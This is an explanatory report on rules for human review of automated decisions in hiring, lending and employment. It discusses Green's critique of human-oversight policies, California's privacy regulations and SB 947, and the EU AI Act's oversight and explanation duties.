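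Researchers could also use random assignment to test the other remedies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who see the prediction with reasons linked to the evidence. Researchers should record decision times, corrections and the severity of errors, and check whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

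### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and identified two problems. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame a low-level employee instead of the managers who bought the system.

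Green proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide experimental evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could proceed only after a democratic body had approved it.

The Uber and Cigna cases support the criticism, because both companies defended their decisions by referring to employees who had formally approved them. A company can also use human involvement to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR without having to show that its reviewers reduce errors. The reviewer in the invented case with 102 errors after review might have the authority, training and time that regulators ask for.

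People sometimes do catch errors, as they did in Allegheny County, but this is a weak objection to Green's proposal because an agency with such evidence could present it. A better objection is that reviewers do more than reduce error rates. They can listen to someone whose situation the software was not built for, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Wilson and colleagues, whose participants copied the AI's bias, still advise against removing people from hiring decisions because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software.

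*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticizes discussions of oversight for concentrating on the person who uses the system, when it also matters whether the person being judged can understand, question and change the decision. The same criticism applies to much of this research.

Green's alternative is also hard to transfer to companies, since no elected body approves a lender's software. The nearest equivalents are impact assessments, which companies seldom publish, and consultation with the regulator, which is mandatory only if a high risk remains. Legislators could still adopt the proposal's approach to evidence by allowing a company to claim meaningful human involvement only if it had measured how often its reviewers correct wrong results and reverse right ones. This would cost a large bank little compared with the review itself. A firm that makes 50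 decisions a year could not produce reliable figures and might have to use its supplier's.

### Financial regulators' doubts

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more for firms than having a human in the loop (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). In June, the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers whose firms adopt AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

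The argument is strongest for decisions that are too numerous or too fast for anyone to check. A bank that screens card payments for fraud must decide in less than a second whether to block each one. It can put a senior manager in charge of the system, set limits on wrongly blocked payments and switch to simpler rules if the system exceeds them. None of this requires an employee to approve each block. Putting a senior manager in charge also gives responsibility to someone who can change the software or hire more staff, which a reviewer cannot do.

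Holding a senior manager accountable does not by itself correct individual mistakes, because the manager may know that 2% of refusals are wrong without knowing which ones. Those customers still need someone to reopen their files. British and EU law also give people a right to human intervention in significant automated decisions, whatever a bank's internal arrangements. The accountable manager should therefore receive both the error rates from random samples and what reviewers found when customers complained.

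If a bank tells its supervisor that staff review every refusal, the supervisor could ask for the same figures: how many wrong refusals staff found last month, and how many sound ones they reversed. *AI in financial services*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and from schemes in which firms test AI.

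## Who may act as reviewer under California law and the EU AI Act

The newest rules in California and the EU set out what a reviewer must know, look at and be able to change, but few laws make a company measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

From 1 January 2027, larger companies must comply with the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions. From 1 July 2027, a separate state law, SB 947, will bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. The EU's AI Act requires companies to put trained people in charge of high-risk AI systems, but in 2026 legislators postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027.

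### When a person counts under California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote its rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which protects employees and job applicants as well as consumers. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the act covers companies that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

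The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. The second phrase sounds like a matter of degree. But under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a tool substantially replaces human decision-making only if the company uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

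- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer must meet all three conditions. A recruiter who may overrule a ranking but only glances at the low-scoring applications, as some managers in the ICO's study did, therefore does not qualify.

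California's test resembles the European one, but passing it exempts a company from more obligations. Under the GDPR, a company whose staff are meaningfully involved may still have to write an impact assessment. In California, a tool that leaves the decision to such a person is not automated decision-making technology, so the company does not have to provide advance notice, an opt-out, an appeal or an explanation under these rules. It needs a risk assessment only if another trigger applies, such as the use of sensitive data.

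Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day, has a wider trigger. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision, if their output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. A Colorado employer therefore cannot avoid the law just by having a competent recruiter read every application.

### Opting out or appealing to a person

California's privacy rules cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work and health care, but insurance claims data are exempt. So is much of the data that banks collect from loan applicants, because a federal financial privacy law covers it. The rules will probably matter most to employers and landlords.

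People can normally refuse to let such technology make a significant decision about them, and the company must then decide in another way. If it has already begun processing their data with the tool, it must stop within 15 business days. A company does not have to offer this opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

The reviewer on appeal must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and consider whatever the person submits. The procedure must be easy to use. But the rules do not require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, so a company could assign an appeal to the employee who set the cut-off.

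Most companies will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs, because appeals are cheaper. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a large landlord for flats and its software refuses 3,000 of them. If 5% of all applicants opt out beforehand, staff must decide 500 applications without the software. If 2% of those refused appeal, staff must review only 60. But the opt-out protects applicants better in one respect, because a person looks at their application before they lose the flat.

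A further exception lets employers hire without offering an opt-out or an appeal if they use the tool solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. Neither exception covers promotions, suspensions or dismissals.

The hypothetical employer with 2,000 CVs might therefore not have to give any of its 1,900 rejected applicants a human review in California, although it would in Britain. To rely on the exception, it would need evidence about the tool's results. A ranking that put women in the top 100 only 58% as often as men would be hard to defend without a good explanation. California in effect lets employers monitor outcomes instead of reviewing individual decisions, so an applicant whom a generally accurate tool ranks wrongly has no appeal. The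 rules also do not specify which tests prove that a tool works.

Applicants can still ask how the tool processed their data, what output it produced and how the employer used it. The employer may leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court, a step the CJEU required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Without that step, an excessive claim of secrecy is harder to detect.

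### Assessments that an executive must vouch for

A company that uses the technology for significant decisions must assess the risks before it starts. The written report must explain the tool's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the company will use the output. It must also name the people who supplied the information and those who approved the assessment. At least one approver must have the authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead, which makes it harder to leave the whole task to a junior lawyer.

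If the company bought a tool that its developer trained on personal data, the developer must give the company the facts it needs for the assessment. This partly addresses a problem the ICO found in Britain, where employers often described purchased tools vaguely.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for risk assessments. Companies have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before the start date and continues. They must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. They must keep each assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is longer.

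By 1 April 2028, companies must send the agency a summary of the assessments they did in 2026 and 2027. An executive must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the company carried them out. The agency can also require companies to hand over the full reports within 30 days. These rules therefore provide good evidence that an assessment exists, but they do not require a log of individual reviews.

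Businesses influenced the final scope of the rules. In February 2025, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the draft turned a limited privacy law into "broad AI regulation" and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to confine opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement. The final definition does roughly that. Some businesses still considered the definitions too broad, but the agency disagreed in its replies to comments, *FSOR Appendix B*. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that the agency had significantly narrowed the rules to reduce business costs, though it accepted that Californians would have more protection than people in most states.

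### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The act applies to companies of any size and covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation, even if a manager makes the final decision.

According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

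Under SB 947, the reviewer can block the use of the output but not the dismissal. A reviewer who finds that an employee was late 12 times has to call the output accurate, even if a broken lift caused every delay, unless they can persuade the employer that the output is incomplete. SB 947 also sets no requirements for the reviewer's training, knowledge or position, so the manager who wants to dismiss the employee could corroborate the output.

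The privacy rules continue to apply alongside SB 947. A reviewer who can confirm the figures but cannot change the decision might satisfy SB 947 and still fail the privacy agency's test. A larger employer would then also have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The safer course is to appoint one reviewer who meets the stricter standard.

An employer that relied primarily on the system must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person corroborated the output, and name a human contact. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

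### Is corroboration enough?

The argument against corroboration is that the reviewer may check a recommendation against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse expects packers to scan 80 parcels an hour, and its software recommends dismissing one whose recorded average is 60. The packer actually handles 80, but a faulty scanner misses one parcel in four. A manager who checks the scan records finds the same average and corroborates the recommendation. To find the fault, the manager would have to count the parcels that left the packing station or talk to the packer.

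Checking the original data would still reveal, for instance, that the software had mixed up two employees or had counted a week of sick leave as a week without any scans. But the reviewer cannot catch an error in the data themselves without comparing them with something else, and SB 947 makes that comparison optional.

The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had promised something stronger, "independent verification", in the press release *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. The release on the bill's final passage, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, mentioned only "oversight and verification".

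Workers lost other protections during the negotiations. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages and entitled them to a description of their data instead of a copy of the last 12 months of it. They also deleted most references to account deactivation and changed "worker" to "employee" in the main provisions. SB 947 will therefore probably do little for app drivers who work as independent contractors, as most do in California. Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, still called that week's new labour laws "a breakthrough moment", but said much remained to be done (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

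Employers object that the law is vague and expensive. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes CalChamber's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the chamber also cited compliance costs and potential penalties.

The complaint that SB 947 is vague has some merit, because the bill does not define "primarily". If a manager gives a productivity score and a supervisor's report equal weight, it is unclear whether the employer must corroborate the score. A cautious employer could corroborate every score, but to be fully safe it would also have to send a notice admitting that it relied primarily on software.

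The objection about cost is weaker. If corroboration takes two hours and an employer dismisses 40 people a year this way, the work takes 80 hours a year. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 40 unlawful dismissals would cost $20,000 if each counted as one violation. That may be too little to deter a large company, although the state can also seek court orders and punitive damages.

Under SB 947's strongest provision, once someone shows that an employer used an automated decision system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber. SB 947 requires no review log, but to meet this burden an employer should record what the reviewer read, which source confirmed the output and whether that source was independent of the original data.

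### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes most AI for recruiting and managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems for minor tasks, such as sorting documents, unless they profile people.

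The list would probably not cover a program like Cigna's PxDx, because the insurance entry does not mention decisions on claims. The act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which may exclude a fixed list of diagnosis codes. California's privacy rules do not limit the type of software in this way, but their insurance exemption would keep them from applying to most claims.

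Article 14 applies to the developer, which the act calls the provider. The developer must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

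The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the customer to carry out. For a credit model, the developer might show the underwriter which entries lowered the score, warn when an applicant differs greatly from those in the training data, and make the result as easy to change as to confirm. A tool that shows only a number and a red light would make the third requirement hard to meet.

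The duty on automation bias is modest, because a person can know about the tendency and still follow a wrong recommendation. Article 14 does not require the developer to test how often overseers using the finished product catch its errors. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

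### What the company using the system must do

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system, which the act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. "Support" could reasonably include enough time per case, but the act sets no minimum. It also gives overseers no protection from dismissal comparable to that in the Platform Work Directive.

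Overseers may monitor a system without reviewing individual cases. A bank might satisfy the AI Act if its model refuses thousands of applicants while a trained employee watches the error rates and can switch the model off. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the bank may refuse people this way and what review it must offer them.

The company must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. If the company controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The company must tell applicants and customers that such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

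Companies must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The AP's investigation of Uber went back much further than six months. A system log may record that the software produced a score at 10:02 but not whether anyone read the application, so it cannot replace a review log.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask the company for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone rejected by a manager who relied on a score can use this right even if the manager's involvement was meaningful, which would have helped the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. People can also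 complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, but the act gives them no right to have the decision reviewed.

### How this differs from accountability under the GDPR

The GDPR places its accountability duty on the controller, while the AI Act divides responsibility between the developer and the user. The developer has duties even if it never handles an applicant's data, so the law can apply to a faulty design that hundreds of employers have bought.

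A company can comply with either the AI Act or the GDPR while breaching the other. A lender that trains its overseers, follows the developer's instructions and keeps every log may have met most of its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. But if it keeps refusing people because of other people's debts, it has breached the GDPR's principle of accuracy. A lender with accurate files and a fair appeals procedure could still break the AI Act by appointing an untrained overseer.

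The written assessments overlap more. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that assess consumers' creditworthiness, and life and health insurers. An ordinary employer does not need this assessment for a recruitment tool, though it normally needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.

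Article 27 of the AI Act lets a company build on its GDPR impact assessment. Both assessments must describe the process and its risks, so a lender can write those parts once. For the GDPR, it adds why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and seeks its data protection officer's advice. For the AI Act, it adds how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and how the lender will handle complaints and failures. The lender must send the AI Act results to the AI supervisory authority, but it has to consult the data protection regulator only if a high risk remains.

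The developer's instructions can supply much of the technical detail, and Article 26 requires companies to use them for their GDPR assessments. California's privacy agency accepts an assessment written for another law if the company adds whatever is missing. A company that operates in both places could therefore keep one main document with a short supplement for each law. It would still need to test its own decisions, because the developer's error rates may have been measured on different applicants.

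### The delay and the new permission for bias checks

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators postponed most of those for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment and credit software, until 2 December 2027 through an omnibus law on the AI Act. That law is separate from the pending proposal on Article 22 of the GDPR. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late.

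The delay leaves people with less protection for another 16 months, although the GDPR still applies. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is not itself postponed, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are. The right is therefore probably of little use before the new date. Systems already on the market by then will generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their developers change the design significantly. A company that buys a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the oversight features that Article 14 requires.

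The omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. Originally, the AI Act let only developers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias, and only where strictly necessary. The new text extends this permission to companies that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. The Commission had wanted to loosen the strict necessity requirement, but legislators kept it.

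This helps the hypothetical lender that wanted to know whether its model refused more people of one ethnic origin. If it bought the model, it can now run this test itself rather than leave it to the developer. It must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other companies, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. It also needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR.

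The permission does not require applicants to state their ethnic origin. If only a third of them answer, and those who expect discrimination are less likely to do so, the lender could underestimate the gap. Estimates of ethnic origin from names and addresses, like those at Upstart, would probably also count as special category data and need the same safeguards.

### The rules side by side

| | California privacy rules | California's SB 947 | EU AI Act |
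|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant decision without human involvement, at a company above the size thresholds | Discipline or dismissal that relies solely or primarily on software | Use of a high-risk AI system, even with a person involved |
| Reviewer's qualifications | Can interpret the output, analyses all relevant information and can change the decision | None specified | Competence, training, authority and support |
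| Timing of review | Before the decision, to avoid the rules, or on appeal afterwards | Before the employer uses the output | Oversight while the system is in use, but no review of every case |
| Records | Risk assessment, kept for at least five years | Written notice to the employee, and in practice proof of corroboration | System logs for at least six months, plus a rights assessment for lenders and some others |
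| Remedy | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions for hiring, work allocation and pay; explanation on request | Description of the employee's data; enforcement by the Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors | Explanation on request; complaint to the authority |
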